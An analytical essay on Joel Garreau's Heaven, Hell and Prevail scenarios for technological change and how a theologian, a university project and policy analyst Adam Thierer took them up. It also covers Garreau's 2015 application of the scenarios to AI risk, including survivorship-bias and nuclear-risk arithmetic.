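# The Influence of Joel Garreau's Heaven, Hell and Prevail Scenarios on Debate about Technology Risk

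## The three scenarios in Radical Evolution and Bostrom's objection to them

In *Radical Evolution* (Doubleday, 2005), the American journalist Joel Garreau described three scenarios for what fast technological change might do to human beings, called Heaven, Hell and Prevail. In Heaven, technology brings enormous benefits more or less by itself. In Hell, it destroys much of humanity or of the living world. In Prevail, people choose which technologies to slow down and which to speed up, so technology does not determine the outcome. A theologian, a university project and a policy analyst later used the scenarios, and Garreau applied them to artificial intelligence in 2015. Many people have divided the future into a good case, a bad case and something messier without reading Garreau, so similarity alone is weak evidence of his influence. The evidence is firm only when a writer names him or his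 scenarios.

### Garreau, the GRIN technologies and the Curve

Garreau was a reporter and editor at The Washington Post who had written two books on the geography of American life before *Radical Evolution*. He later moved to Arizona State University, where his staff profile, *Joel Garreau*, lists him as an emeritus professor. In *The Future of Human Nature*, the prologue to *Radical Evolution*, he remembers the late 1990s as a time of astonishing inventions and dull headlines. He wondered why, if the internet mattered as much as the printing press, it had not produced anything like the Reformation. He decided that culture trails technology. The upheavals of the 1960s had followed the missiles, mainframes and television sets of the 1950s, so he thought a new upheaval was due. He expected it to concern human nature itself, because engineers who had always used their tools to change the environment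 were starting to use them to change minds, metabolisms and offspring.

Garreau calls these tools the GRIN technologies: genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology, which is the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms. Advances in each contribute to the others, and together they produce what he calls the Curve, exponential change like that described by Moore's Law, the rule that computing power doubles about every 18 months. Garreau counts nearly thirty doublings so far, according to the biologist James Bradley's review of the book in the religion-and-science journal Zygon (Bradley (2007), *Odysseans of the Twenty-First Century*). Thirty doublings multiply a quantity by about a billion. Kurzweil argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that the doubling should continue because, as a process such as computation becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more resources,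 and the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.

Bradley doubted that the Curve applied to all four technologies. He pointed out that objective data for it existed only for information technology, and that few of Garreau's sources were working laboratory scientists, who know how long even a modest discovery takes. In his own field, he expected nearly imperceptible changes to accumulate slowly.

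The Singularity is the point at which the Curve rises almost vertically and everyday life stops making sense. Some of its believers expected it before 2030, with machine intelligence matching or surpassing human intelligence soon afterwards.

### Heaven and Hell

In the Heaven Scenario, something far grander than present-day humanity replaces it within two generations. The scenario's main advocate is Ray Kurzweil, who invented the flatbed scanner and a text-to-speech synthesizer. Thompson (2007) notes in *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present* that Kurzweil plans to live for a thousand years. Kurzweil treats existing brain implants for deafness and Parkinson's disease as crude forerunners of billions of microscopic robots that will work in the brain, and he expects minds eventually to outlast their bodies. Disease and poverty disappear, and beauty, wisdom and peace increase, without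 anyone having to steer these changes.

In the Hell Scenario, humanity meets a catastrophic end within about 25 years. Garreau uses Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, as its spokesman. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in Wired magazine in April 2000, Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make human beings an endangered species. He reasoned that these technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, might not require rare materials or the budget of a large state. Some of their products could also copy themselves, so one engineered pathogen or one badly designed nanomachine might be enough to cause a catastrophe. He also worried about computers surpassing human intelligence. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that scientists should give up some lines of research altogether. Sid Karin (2000), who directed a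 national supercomputing partnership, reported that summer that Joy had repeated the warning at Aspen Institute forums and on CNN.

It also drew replies, including Brown and Duguid's *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), which granted that the new technologies posed a profound challenge but criticized the tunnel vision in most technological prophecy. They argued that technology's path will look unavoidable if society is ignored. Their complaint is close to what Garreau called Prevail four years later.

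Garreau describes Heaven and Hell as having the same plot, in which a revolution is coming and people can do little but hold on. Both rest on technological determinism, the view that technology drives history and leaves little room for human choice.

### Prevail

The third scenario takes its name from William Faulkner's 1950 Nobel Prize speech, in which he said that man would not merely endure but prevail. Its main advocate is Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician who gave virtual reality its name. In *Prevail*, the book's sixth chapter, Garreau allows for any number of versions of the scenario, all based on two principles. The first is that humans have an uncanny record of muddling through, finding unlikely paths to improbable futures when failure seemed certain. The second is that this record depends on ordinary people who rise to the occasion against terrible odds because it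 is the right thing to do. His stock example is Britain, the "nation of shopkeepers", standing up to Nazi Germany. He also likes the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes he will go to hell for it.

Lanier adds two propositions to these. The first is that even if technology advances exponentially, people can still shape its effects on human nature and society in creative and unpredictable ways. The second is that the measure of success is the growing intensity of links between humans rather than between transistors. Lanier thinks that if people do pass beyond present human nature, many of them will do it together, and that a lone superman would not count.

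Lanier arrives at this measure by criticizing two older ones. Technological and economic progress is easy to count, but counting it suggests that the meaning of humanity comes down to zeros and ones. He believes moral progress is real, but pursuing it to its limit takes more energy than people have and can end in holy war, because whoever defines the good expects everybody else to love it too. So he proposes a third "ramp", connection, which starts with spoken language and climbs through writing, drama, printing and the telephone to the internet. He calls it a ramp because he sees a gradual rise, with no acceleration and no Singularity at the top. He judges progress by whether people come to understand one another in more and better ways while staying different.

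Garreau rules out reading Prevail as a midpoint between Heaven and Hell, though Bradley puts it somewhere between the two and Thompson calls it middle-of-the-road. He writes that the thinking of Kurzweil, Joy and Lanier "describes a triangle", with Lanier off in another territory altogether. Lanier agrees with Kurzweil that nobody is likely to stop radical evolution by wishing it away, and with Joy that the Curve could bring mortal danger, but he disagrees with both about whether the Curve has a preordained result. Someone halfway between Kurzweil and Joy would expect a mixture of good and bad and might still think that people had no say in it. Prevail is a view about what determines the outcome, which is a separate question from how optimistic or pessimistic to be about it.

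Garreau also sets a demanding test for Prevail. People must succeed, "in practical ways", in slowing changes they regard as bad or speeding up changes they regard as good. Rhetoric does not count, nor does a protest that merely pushes the work from North America to Asia. One of his nine early warning signs of Prevail is that researchers voluntarily stop working on topics they consider too dangerous.

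The parts of the Prevail scenario do not fit together as well as the chapter's cheerful tone suggests. Its principles describe how people cope under pressure, but people can cope admirably with a technology without slowing it at all. Lanier's measure tracks something different, the growth of human connection. Garreau's main example of this connection ramp is "swarming", in which people with mobile phones gather at short notice and without leaders, as the crowds did that helped drive President Joseph Estrada from office in the Philippines in 2001. Swarming may well increase human connection, but it is a poor example of people steering a technology, since the phones spread as fast as they would have anyway. Garreau also admits that the scenario gives no path to its outcome. He says the mean-spirited may accuse it of expecting a very large miracle, and the more sympathetic many millions of small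 ones.

### What a scenario is for

Garreau offers all of this as scenarios rather than forecasts. A scenario is a possible future that a writer constructs so that people notice what they have been taking for granted. In an example from the prologue, set some fifteen years ahead, a daughter comes home from her first months at law school and tries to describe classmates who have total recall, hardly sleep and message one another silently. Garreau says this is not a prediction but a picture of what the world could be like if some of the engineering under way when he wrote worked. It is meant to get parents thinking about the present.

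Garreau closes the Prevail chapter with a summary in the scenario planner's format. Predetermined elements are those a planner can treat as settled, and his entry for Prevail is "Few". He names two critical uncertainties, the open questions that will decide the outcome. One is whether the curves of technological change accelerate smoothly or can slow, reverse and stop. The other is whether a smooth curve in technology would produce a smooth curve in human culture. Early warning signs are events that would suggest the scenario is coming true, so the exercise can be checked, at least in principle.

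Garreau discusses embedded assumptions, the unproven beliefs underneath a scenario, in the body of the chapter. When someone in a scenario exercise exclaims that something can't happen, he takes it as a sure sign of such a belief, probably one that nobody has examined. He finds that Heaven and Hell rest on the assumption that enough logic and evidence make it possible to project human destiny reliably. Prevail rests on the assumption that human fortunes will not follow the technological curve even if that curve is smooth. He cites the followers of Malthus, who expected industrial development to end in starvation, when the problem turned out to be obesity. One failed projection does not prove much, and Garreau does not claim that it does. He calls Prevail a hunch, a faith in "human cussedness".

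Garreau writes that it is dangerously wrong to assign probabilities to scenarios and ignore the unlikely ones, because improbable, high-impact events are the ones that really shock. His example is Pearl Harbor. He imagines one reader dying among millions of others and wishing more attention had been paid to Bill Joy, and another waking up to a greater-than-human intelligence and dimly recalling that Ray Kurzweil had mentioned it. This is a good argument against discarding unlikely scenarios, but not against estimating their likelihood. A small chance of an enormous loss is a good reason to prepare, and someone has to judge that chance before deciding how much to prepare.

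### Bostrom's review

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association and one of Garreau's interviewees, reviewed the book for Scientific American in June 2005, in *The Future of Humankind*. Most of the review is good-humoured summary, and only a few sentences are critical. Bostrom finds the scenarios poorly delineated and cannot tell whether Garreau means all of them as separate possibilities. He also thinks that Hell combines different kinds of worry. Joy fears direct threats to human survival, such as bioterrorism, while Leon Kass, then chairman of President Bush's Council on Bioethics, fears that the quest for technological mastery will undermine human dignity.

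Other reviewers inadvertently support Bostrom's objection that the scenarios are poorly delineated, because they disagree with him on how many there are. Bostrom lists five, since Garreau also wrote up the Curve and the Singularity as scenarios. The reviewer of *Radical Evolution* in Publishers Weekly counted four, adding "Transcend", the chapter after Prevail, and Bradley and Thompson counted three. Garreau's warning signs also do little to distinguish the scenarios. One sign of Heaven is that the phrase "The Singularity" enters common usage, which would seem to fit Hell just as well, and one "early" sign of Hell is that large parts of the human race are already dying.

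Garreau never states an answer, but Chapter 6 contains what is needed for one. All three scenarios start from the Curve. Heaven and Hell then pass through a Singularity, while Lanier's Prevail never reaches one. On this reading, the Curve and the Singularity are stages on the way to a future, which agrees with the prologue, where "at least three alternative futures" flow from accelerating change. But a problem remains within Prevail. One of its warning signs is that Moore's Law runs into physical limits. If chips stop improving for that reason, nobody has chosen the outcome, and Garreau would be crediting human agency with what was only luck.

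Garreau answers the question about separate possibilities in the prologue, where he says the future is usually a combination of all the stories that people construct to anticipate it. This answer works well for outcomes, since the same decade could bring both a cure for a terrible disease and an engineered plague. It works less well for the claims about what drives events, because the course of a given technology cannot be both fixed in advance and open to human choice.

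Separating what drives change from how it turns out also reveals a gap in Garreau's scenarios. Change that people don't steer goes well in Heaven and badly in Hell, while in Prevail people steer it and it goes well. Garreau has no name for a scenario in which people steer change effectively but the outcome is terrible, perhaps because those making the choices were selfish. Thompson, a professor of religion who thought Garreau too hopeful about human decisions, wished for a chapter called "Flounder" to contrast with "Prevail".

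The complaint about Hell is the hardest to answer, because three reviewers described the scenario differently. Thompson describes the destruction of the species within a quarter of a century. Bradley's abstract describes the loss of our biological identity and perhaps of liberal democracy, which was the worry of the political economist Francis Fukuyama, whom Garreau also placed under Hell. The Publishers Weekly review describes damaged food crops and babies with unexpected deformities. Lumping these outcomes together matters a good deal for existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Tight control of dangerous pathogens might help against what Joy feared, but it would do nothing about a world in which everyone survives, the enhancements work as advertised, and people have lost something that Kass thought essential.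 Chapter 6 blurs the distinction further, because Lanier's own great fear there is a "slow suicide through nerdification", in which people shrink themselves to suit their machines. That fear is much closer to Kass's than to Joy's.

Garreau could reply that he sorts futures by whether people have a say in them, so extinction and indignity belong together whenever people cannot change the course of technology. That would be consistent with the rest of chapter 6, but it makes Joy an odd choice of spokesman. Joy urged scientists to relinquish dangerous research, which would be pointless if they had no choice. If they had followed his advice, Garreau would have had to count that as a sign of Prevail.

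## Three adoptions: a theologian, a university project and a policy analyst

### Thompson's prophet and seer

Philip Hefner, the editor of *Zygon*, printed two responses to *Radical Evolution* back to back in December 2007. His editorial, *Science and Well-Winnowed Wisdom* (Hefner, 2007), introduced Bradley's response as coming from biology and Thompson's as coming from theology. The journal's *Index to Volume 42* (2007) lists no other responses to the book.

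Thompson's title calls Garreau a "prophetic seer", and he means both words seriously. As Thompson describes them, the prophets of the Hebrew Bible spoke of disaster so that people would act in time to avert it, and mostly did not claim to know a fixed future. He calls Garreau a seer because Garreau had talked to a number of visionaries and assembled what they saw into an apocalyptic picture of the near future. This is a fair account of what Garreau says scenarios are for, but it fits Bill Joy even better, since Joy foretold a catastrophe and told people what to give up to escape it.

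Thompson favours Prevail partly by elimination. He finds Heaven too blissful, Hell too pernicious and Prevail "just right". That is a weak argument, because how pleasant a future sounds has no bearing on whether it will happen. His better argument is about freedom. Heaven and Hell both present the future as unstoppable, whereas Thompson believes that people are free and responsible, and that they partly shape human nature. Only Prevail is compatible with that belief.

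Thompson changes the Prevail scenario by combining it with the next chapter, "Transcend", into a single "Prevail-Transcend" view. In "Transcend", Garreau talks to Nick Bostrom and other transhumanists, who hope to use technology to lengthen life and enlarge human abilities. As a result of this combination, Lanier's idea of a slow growth in human connection receives less attention, and much of what Thompson objects to is the transhumanists' confidence that humans will progress to a posthuman state.

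His theology adds sin and divine promise. Sin, for him, is chiefly the tendency of human decisions to be self-centred, which he regards as an established fact. His evidence from the book is that Garreau took many of his examples of advanced technology from DARPA, the American military's research agency. People steer technology towards some purpose, which in this case was defence. Divine promise means that a relationship with God, whom he calls the "Possibilizer", gives people possibilities they would not otherwise have. He doubts that these include a bodiless, angelic existence. He wanted a chapter called "Limit" to answer "Transcend", and he recommends less of the "transhumanist elixir" and more of a "pantransentheistic potion". He does not define "pantransentheistic", which seems to be built on panentheism, the view that the world exists within God while God also exceeds it.

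Thompson's point about sin is a serious difficulty for Prevail, and a reader with no religious beliefs can accept it. Garreau's second principle relies on ordinary people doing the right thing under pressure, and Thompson replies that they often act selfishly. His point about promise will persuade only those who share his faith, though his theology does allow for the very large miracle that Prevail might need.

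Bradley thought the scenarios oversimplified the future but helped readers new to the technologies organize their thoughts. He read Prevail as a prediction that humanity would muddle through "basically intact". He added his own warning that altering one or a few genes was, with a few exceptions, neither a safe nor a realistic way to enhance people in the foreseeable future. When researchers disable a gene with a known and vital function in a mouse, the animal often shows no visible defect, probably because other genes do the same job or take it over. In other experiments, disabling one gene causes changes that seem unrelated to its known function. Bradley expected change to come slowly and the hard decisions to fall to distant descendants, so he wanted public schools to teach the ethics of science and technology as a formal subject.

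### The Prevail Project

Garreau himself turned Prevail from a scenario into a programme. He directed "The Prevail Project: Wise Governance for Challenging Futures" at Arizona State University's law school. The university announced the project's website in the ASU News article *Prevail Project launches global gathering place*. The site probably opened in 2011 or 2012, because its recommended reading included Sherry Turkle's *Alone Together*, published in 2011, and Bill McKibben was campaigning against a tar-sands oil pipeline at the time.

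Garreau wanted a place where everybody from his mother to the inventors of new technologies could discuss how to shape the future rather than be controlled by it. Readers could join groups on human enhancement, education, foresight and faster communities, and become authors themselves. The purpose was to "accelerate this social response to match or exceed the pace of technological change", a hope Garreau calls the second curve.

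In the book, people prevail by slowing the changes they dislike or speeding up the ones they want. The project instead set out to make society quicker at coping with technology, which can happen without any change in the technology's pace. This makes Prevail easier to work towards, since nobody has to stop anything, but it also makes success harder to recognise.

The opening essays interpret "prevailing" in very different ways. Bruce Sterling, the science fiction writer, called it a "moral act". He compared it to peering through the keyhole of Pandora's box and added that "whoever breaks that box has to own it". For Jamais Cascio, a scenario designer and writer on emerging technologies, prevailing meant seeing technologies as expressions of ourselves, not as degrading human nature. He wrote that "our technologies will, as they always have, make us who we are". McKibben, an environmental writer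 who had also written a book against human genetic engineering, was prevailing through non-violent resistance to the pipeline, though he admitted that the odds were against him. Jay Ogilvy, a founder of the scenario-planning firm Global Business Network, stayed closest to Lanier and wrote about a gradual ramp of human connection.

McKibben comes closest to the test in *Radical Evolution* because he was trying to stop something in particular, but the test requires success, and an oil pipeline is hardly a GRIN technology. Cascio's definition is the furthest from the test, because technologies could also make us who we are in Heaven and Hell, whether or not anybody had chosen them. Sterling's definition concerns who must answer for the consequences, which matters most when nobody has managed to contain the technology. People on a discussion site can disagree this much, and may even need to,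 but people watching for a scenario's early warning signs have to agree on what those signs are.

Michael Crow, the university's president, called the website a bold experiment, but its results are unclear, as is when the project ended. The project is also limited evidence of Garreau's influence, because he ran it himself. It does show that a law school was willing to host a project on his scenario, and that several well-known writers were willing to use his word and argue about its meaning. The standard in Garreau's own book excludes rhetoric, so by that standard essays and videos could at most have prepared people to prevail.

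### Thierer and the art of muddling through

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst then at the market-oriented Mercatus Center at George Mason University, used the scenarios in an argument about regulation. In his essay *Muddling Through* (2014), on the blog Technology Liberation Front, he asked how people have repeatedly adapted to technologies that upset their habits, norms and laws. In 2010 he had sorted writers on technology into optimists and pessimists. He now regretted not having known of Garreau's "similar (and much better)" framing, and he adopted it.

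Thierer adopted all three scenarios but applied them to much smaller matters. His pessimists include Jacques Ellul, Lewis Mumford and Neil Postman, who feared that technical systems would come to dominate people or hollow out their culture. He describes people muddling through troubles such as spam, phones ringing in theatres and drivers distracted by their screens, whereas Garreau's Hell included the possible extinction of humanity within a generation. People's success in coping with email is some evidence that they can adapt, but little evidence that they could cope with engineered pathogens.

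His main example is photography. In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis complained in the Harvard Law Review that "instantaneous photographs" had invaded private life, and their article became the most famous ever written on privacy law. Cameras spread anyway, and people grew used to them and developed manners that discouraged the worst uses. Thierer expects the same to happen with drones and wearable cameras. He attributes such adjustments to resilience, the capacity to keep one's core purpose when circumstances change dramatically, and to social pressure. One of his examples of social pressure is the public's scorn for people wearing Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera.

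Thierer concedes that the process sometimes "really sucks". He also accepts an objection from Michael Sacasas, a critic of technology, that people's eventual adjustment to a change does not prove the change harmless. Thierer replies that the two sides may never agree on a standard for judging this, and may have to settle for "something gained, something lost". This candid answer weakens his conclusion that people "come out better" for having muddled through. Without an agreed standard, the history of adaptation shows that people adapted but leaves open whether they were right to put up with the changes.

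The phrase in Thierer's title has an older history in political science, which his essay does not discuss. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), Charles Lindblom compared two ways of making public policy. Under the first, the root method, an official settles on the values to pursue, lists every possible policy, works out the consequences of each and picks the best. Lindblom thought this was impossible for any complicated problem, because officials lack the knowledge and the public disagrees about the values. Under the second, the branch method, officials compare a few policies that differ only slightly from the present one, choose one that enough people can agree on, see what happens and adjust it. Lindblom thought officials already worked this way and should do so more deliberately. Because each step is small, a mistake is likely to be small too, and officials can usually correct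 it at the next step.

Lindblom was defending a way of governing by small policy steps, which could as easily be modest regulations as decisions to leave inventors alone. His method also depends on steps small enough to correct, and exponential technology may not come in steps of that size. Garreau uses "muddling through" more loosely, for the human habit of getting out of desperate situations by unlikely means. Thierer's use is looser still and covers almost any process by which people get used to things.

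### Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle

Thierer states his policy conclusion most clearly in *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2016), the revised edition of a 2014 book. He opens by asking whether inventors must get officials' approval before they release something new. Under the precautionary principle, as he defines it, regulators should hold an invention back until its developers can prove that it will do no harm. Permissionless innovation generally lets people experiment without approval, and society deals with problems as they arise, unless somebody makes a compelling case that the invention will cause serious harm. The two rules differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. Thierer says his position allows some precaution where a rigorous cost-benefit analysis supports it.

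Thierer defines the precautionary principle in its strict form. Winter and Bullock (2026) describe milder forms in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance. The European Union's version weighs the cost of regulating against the cost of failing to regulate, which is fairly close to the exception Thierer allows. Other scholars reserve the principle for catastrophes such as extinction, arguing that even a small chance of an unlimited loss outweighs a large but finite benefit.

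It is harder to say how much of Thierer's outlook came from Garreau. The best evidence is an exchange in the comments under the essay on the Technology Liberation Front site (2014). A reader asked why Thierer had left out Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), which describes people who recoil from any unplanned future. Thierer answered that Postrel's book was the foundation of *Permissionless Innovation* and that he cited her there more than anyone else. He said he had used Garreau because the Heaven and Hell framing suited that essay. So Garreau gave Thierer a good way to present a position he already held on other grounds.

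Later signs of Garreau's influence on Thierer are faint. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2016) reproduces a passage from the revised book that closely follows a sentence in the 2014 essay and adds, "We prevailed and prospered." The verb may echo Garreau's Prevail scenario, but it is too common to establish a link. Thierer also keeps a running list of his writing on AI, and none of its titles up to April 2025 mentions Garreau. Titles seldom name sources, but the list gives no sign that the scenarios became a regular part of his work on AI.

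### Would Garreau call it prevailing?

Thierer's reading has support in *Radical Evolution*. Muddling through is the first of Garreau's two principles, and Thierer accurately quotes him as saying that in Prevail people shape and adapt technology "in entirely new directions". According to Thompson's summary, Garreau also discusses the precautionary principle in connection with Hell, so Thierer did not invent the link between precaution and pessimism. Garreau also insists that muddling through is active, because people push back against their tools and change them.

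Thierer leaves out Garreau's test of whether people have actually changed a technology's pace. In most of his examples, people change their manners while the technology continues to advance. Google Glass is the exception, since public dislike could hurt sales. He also writes that some social adaptation will always be required and that "Law can only slightly slow that inevitability; it can't stop it entirely." This sounds much like the determinism Garreau attributed to Heaven and Hell, though Thierer is more optimistic about how people cope.

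The two positions are compatible when researchers stop voluntarily. Thierer prefers social pressure and voluntary self-regulation to official commands, so a moratorium that scientists imposed on themselves would be consistent with his principles. His response to the pause proposal of March 2023 suggests that he would still be reluctant to welcome one. In that proposal, an open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories had done so, it would have been one of Garreau's early warning signs of Prevail. Thierer and his co-authors, in a passage that Technology Liberation Front reproduces, opposed "freezing AI" and wanted new regulatory tools to follow "actual, rather than anticipated," problems.

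Thierer's main objection to a pause was that it would not work. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the R Street Institute, Thierer (2023) argues that many countries would never give up AI capabilities while their adversaries were developing them. Garreau could accept this argument, since he too refused to count a protest as prevailing if it merely drove the work from North America to Asia. They would disagree about a pause that did work. Garreau could count it as prevailing if people had good reason to think the work dangerous, but Thierer would still object to the loss of inventions and of chances to learn by trial and error, and would want the pause's advocates to prove that it was worth those losses.

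Garreau also took the losers in past upheavals more seriously than Thierer does in his essay. At an event that the Council on Foreign Relations published as *As Technological Change Accelerates, Can Policy Keep Up?*, he considered the familiar argument that the Luddites, the English workers who smashed textile machinery, were wrong because displaced workers found better jobs in the cities. He agreed that they did, but said that "meanwhile, they lost their jobs", and that a great deal of revolution, war and death occurred along what people now draw as a smooth curve. He also said that the American government had paid for nearly all the technology under discussion, and he credited the Navy with working on the ethics of robots that can fire without a human decision. Garreau describes a government that helps to create the problem and to muddle through it, while Thierer presents government mostly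 as a source of delay.

### The objection from nuclear weapons

Winter and Bullock name Thierer as a leading defender of leaving AI to the market, with the government enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards. They have some sympathy for this view, because they think that overregulation of nuclear power caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear electricity would have prevented, and that the American government's hands-off treatment of the early internet has turned out well. But they object that Thierer's position tacitly assumes AI will not become very powerful. They argue that nobody thinks private individuals should be free to buy nuclear weapons, and that if AI turns out to have military uses as significant as those of nuclear fission, some regulation is certain. The remaining question is whether the government will be able to regulate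 competently.

Thierer's 2023 study contains most of an answer. He accepts that some AI applications, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition, may call for precaution. The R Street Institute's key points for *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* add that treaties and sanctions can help against some malicious uses of AI, as they did with nuclear and chemical weapons. Thierer would therefore probably say that he too favours rules for weapons, and that the analogy supports controls on dangerous uses but not a licence for every powerful model. He would probably add that heavy restrictions bring existential risks of their own, because they may deprive society of technologies that could reduce other dangers.

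This deals with the analogy reasonably well but does less to answer Winter and Bullock's argument about time. They point out that recruiting experts, building secure testing facilities and drafting flexible legal powers takes years, so a government that waits for unmistakable evidence of danger will probably act too late and too clumsily. They want it to spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate, while holding off from regulating too much for now. Thierer expects solutions to be "cobbled together on the fly" through constant communication among governments, developers and professional bodies. He has also argued for a "learning period moratorium", a pause on new AI regulation while the technology develops. A government could observe such a moratorium and still hire the experts, so the two proposals are less opposed than they look. They still disagree about whether improvisation can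 keep pace with AI, which a history of cameras and smartphones cannot settle.

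## Garreau's 2015 application of the scenarios to AI

Garreau (2015), in *Stratfor on How Machines Could Affect Human Life*, argued that people's improvised responses might keep pace with AI if those responses sped up too. He wrote the column in September 2015 for Stratfor, a company that sells geopolitical analysis, and the commentator Bill O'Reilly's website reposted it. Elon Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and many AI researchers had recently warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves until people can no longer control them. Steve Wozniak of Apple and Bill Gates of Microsoft had said they shared the concern.

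### From Heaven to Hell in a few months

According to Garreau, the fashionable prediction in Silicon Valley for almost a decade was that technology would cure ignorance, pain and even death, whatever anybody did. Within a few months, the prediction became that AI would be the last thing people ever invented, and that they could do frighteningly little about it.

Garreau recognised the pattern from Bill Joy's 2000 Wired article. Technologists start by taking Kurzweil seriously. Then it occurs to them that the same machines could have the opposite effect. They see no third possibility, so they switch to the other prediction and turn against their own creations.

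Garreau compares the warnings to Einstein's warning to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, and thinks the people issuing them are "doing the species a favor". He considers both futures credible as scenarios, but objects that their advocates present them as predictions. Both groups assume that humanity's future will follow the smooth curve of Moore's Law, either up or down, which is the determinism he had already criticised in *Radical Evolution*.

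This description fits some forecasts better than it fits the people Garreau names. In January 2015 Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, which suggests he did not think the outcome was settled. Like Joy, he believed that the danger was real and that people could do something about it.

### The second curve

Garreau concedes that "game-changing challenges" are increasing on a curve. If people wait for "the House Judiciary Committee or some learned university center" to deal with them at the usual pace, the gap between challenges and responses will keep widening. He hopes that bottom-up, "flock-like" responses are also increasing rapidly, on a second curve, in which case he thinks "we have a shot."

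Responses can grow rapidly and still fall behind if challenges grow faster. Suppose challenges double every year and responses double every two years. After six years, challenges have grown 64-fold and responses 8-fold. A society that started level is then eight times behind, and the ratio keeps doubling every two years. To catch up, responses have to double faster than challenges. If responses doubled every nine months, a society that started eight times behind would need nine years to draw level. The Prevail Project's stated aim, to "match or exceed" the pace of technology, reflects this requirement, but the column calls only for rapid growth.

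The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to count challenges and responses in the same units. One good treaty might deal with a hundred challenges. Lanier similarly observed in *Radical Evolution* that people have no units for measuring the sophistication of the United States Constitution. The calculation therefore shows what Garreau would have to establish, but not that the second curve is too slow.

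The second curve also fits badly with Lanier's version of Prevail. In the book, Garreau described Lanier's measure as an increase in the "quantity, quality, variety and complexity" of the ways people connect. In 2015 he repeated those four nouns but called the increase "exponential", although Lanier had said, "I am not saying it's accelerating." If responses grew linearly, adding their starting amount each year, they would be 7 times as large after six years, compared with 64 times for the challenges.

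Lanier could propose a gradual ramp because he doubted that technology's effects on society would follow the Curve. Garreau could no longer rely on that argument once he granted that the challenges do follow it. The book also lists little correlation between exponential technology and the development of society as one of the early warning signs of Prevail, but a second curve that kept up with the first would mean that the two correlate closely. This changed the scenario considerably, and nothing in the column suggests that Garreau noticed.

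### Printing presses, Flight 93 and eBay

Garreau's main evidence for a second curve is the printing press. Someone looking ahead from 1200 would have seen plague and marauding hordes and concluded that humanity was doomed. Around 1450, printing gave people a new way to store and share ideas, and Garreau credits it with the Renaissance, the Enlightenment, democracy and science. He uses this example to argue that a new means of connection can multiply a society's ability to solve problems without anyone directing it, and often in defiance of the powerful.

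His chronology is loose, since the Italian Renaissance was well under way by 1450, but the general point is reasonable. However, more than two centuries passed between Gutenberg and the Enlightenment, and the people Garreau was answering expected dangerous AI in much less time.

Garreau's example of speed is United Airlines Flight 93. On 11 September 2001 its passengers learned by phone about the other hijacked planes and fought back, and the plane never reached its target. Garreau stresses that a small group of people, rather than the Air Force or the White House, stopped it by working out what was happening and acting in under an hour. He admits that the solution was not ideal, because they all died, but writes that "they prevailed."

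This example is awkward for his purpose. The passengers' sacrifice counts as prevailing because there were people on the ground to save, but when a danger threatens the whole species, there is no one outside it to save. The passengers also knew what the hijackers intended only because three other planes had already hit their targets.

The remaining examples are websites. On eBay, more than 100 million people were achieving "complexity without leaders", and Wikipedia "amplifies our minds". Garreau says he has no idea what Twitter is good for, but that it interests him if it upsets every tyrant in the Middle East. By the time he wrote, Syria and Libya were at war and a former general was running Egypt. The websites show that strangers can organise themselves on an enormous scale, which would have surprised most people in 1990. But trading second-hand goods does not address a dangerous technology,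 and none of Garreau's examples of the second curve is a fast, society-wide response to one.

### Seventy years without a nuclear attack

Garreau's strongest case concerns a dangerous technology, nuclear weapons. He writes that nobody in the 1950s would have bet on the world going 70 years without anyone using one in anger. The book had already used this restraint as its model of people stopping something worldwide. He grants that the restraint could end "in the next 20 minutes", but he counts three generations of avoiding the danger as prevailing.

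If the chance of a nuclear attack had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through 70 years without one would have been 0.99^70, or about 49%. At 5% a year, it would have been about 3%. Someone who began by thinking these two risks equally likely should therefore end up thinking the lower one about 18 times as likely.

The record is much weaker evidence about whether the risk is 1% or 0.1%. The chance of 70 years without an attack is about 93% at a yearly risk of 0.1%, and about half at 1%. A yearly risk of 1% would still leave roughly even odds of an attack in the next 70 years. Garreau is right that the gloomiest forecasters of the 1950s were probably wrong, but their mistake does not mean the danger is small.

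We also can't tell from the arithmetic why the attacks never came. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite alarm reporting American missiles was false. Garreau could cite him as an ordinary person who rose to the occasion, and a sceptic could reply that it was lucky Petrov was on duty that night. Both would have a point. Much of the rest of the story involves governments and their deterrent forces, hotlines and treaties. Protest movements put pressure on governments, but the overall effort was hardly leaderless. So even if people did prevail over nuclear weapons, that is weak evidence for a bottom-up second curve.

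Governments refrained from using the weapons, but they still built tens of thousands of them. If the danger from AI begins when somebody builds a sufficiently capable system, people would have to refrain from building it.

### Luck and survivorship

Garreau expects believers in the Hell scenario to attribute the nuclear record to luck. He answers "Maybe," but argues that when a species has made its own luck for millennia, "you have to start wondering how."

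The difficulty with Garreau's argument is survivorship bias, the error of judging a risk only from the cases that survived it. If a thousand planets each had an intelligent species with a 90% chance of destroying itself, about a hundred species would survive. Each of them could cite its unbroken record of survival and make the same argument as Garreau's column, even though it had faced a 90% chance of destruction.

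Garreau comes close to making this objection himself. He ends by noting that we can detect no other intelligent life. He suggests that perhaps every intelligent species eventually gains the power to direct its own evolution, and that this is a final exam that "everybody else flunked". If so, those species also had a perfect record until they failed, so ours should not give us much confidence.

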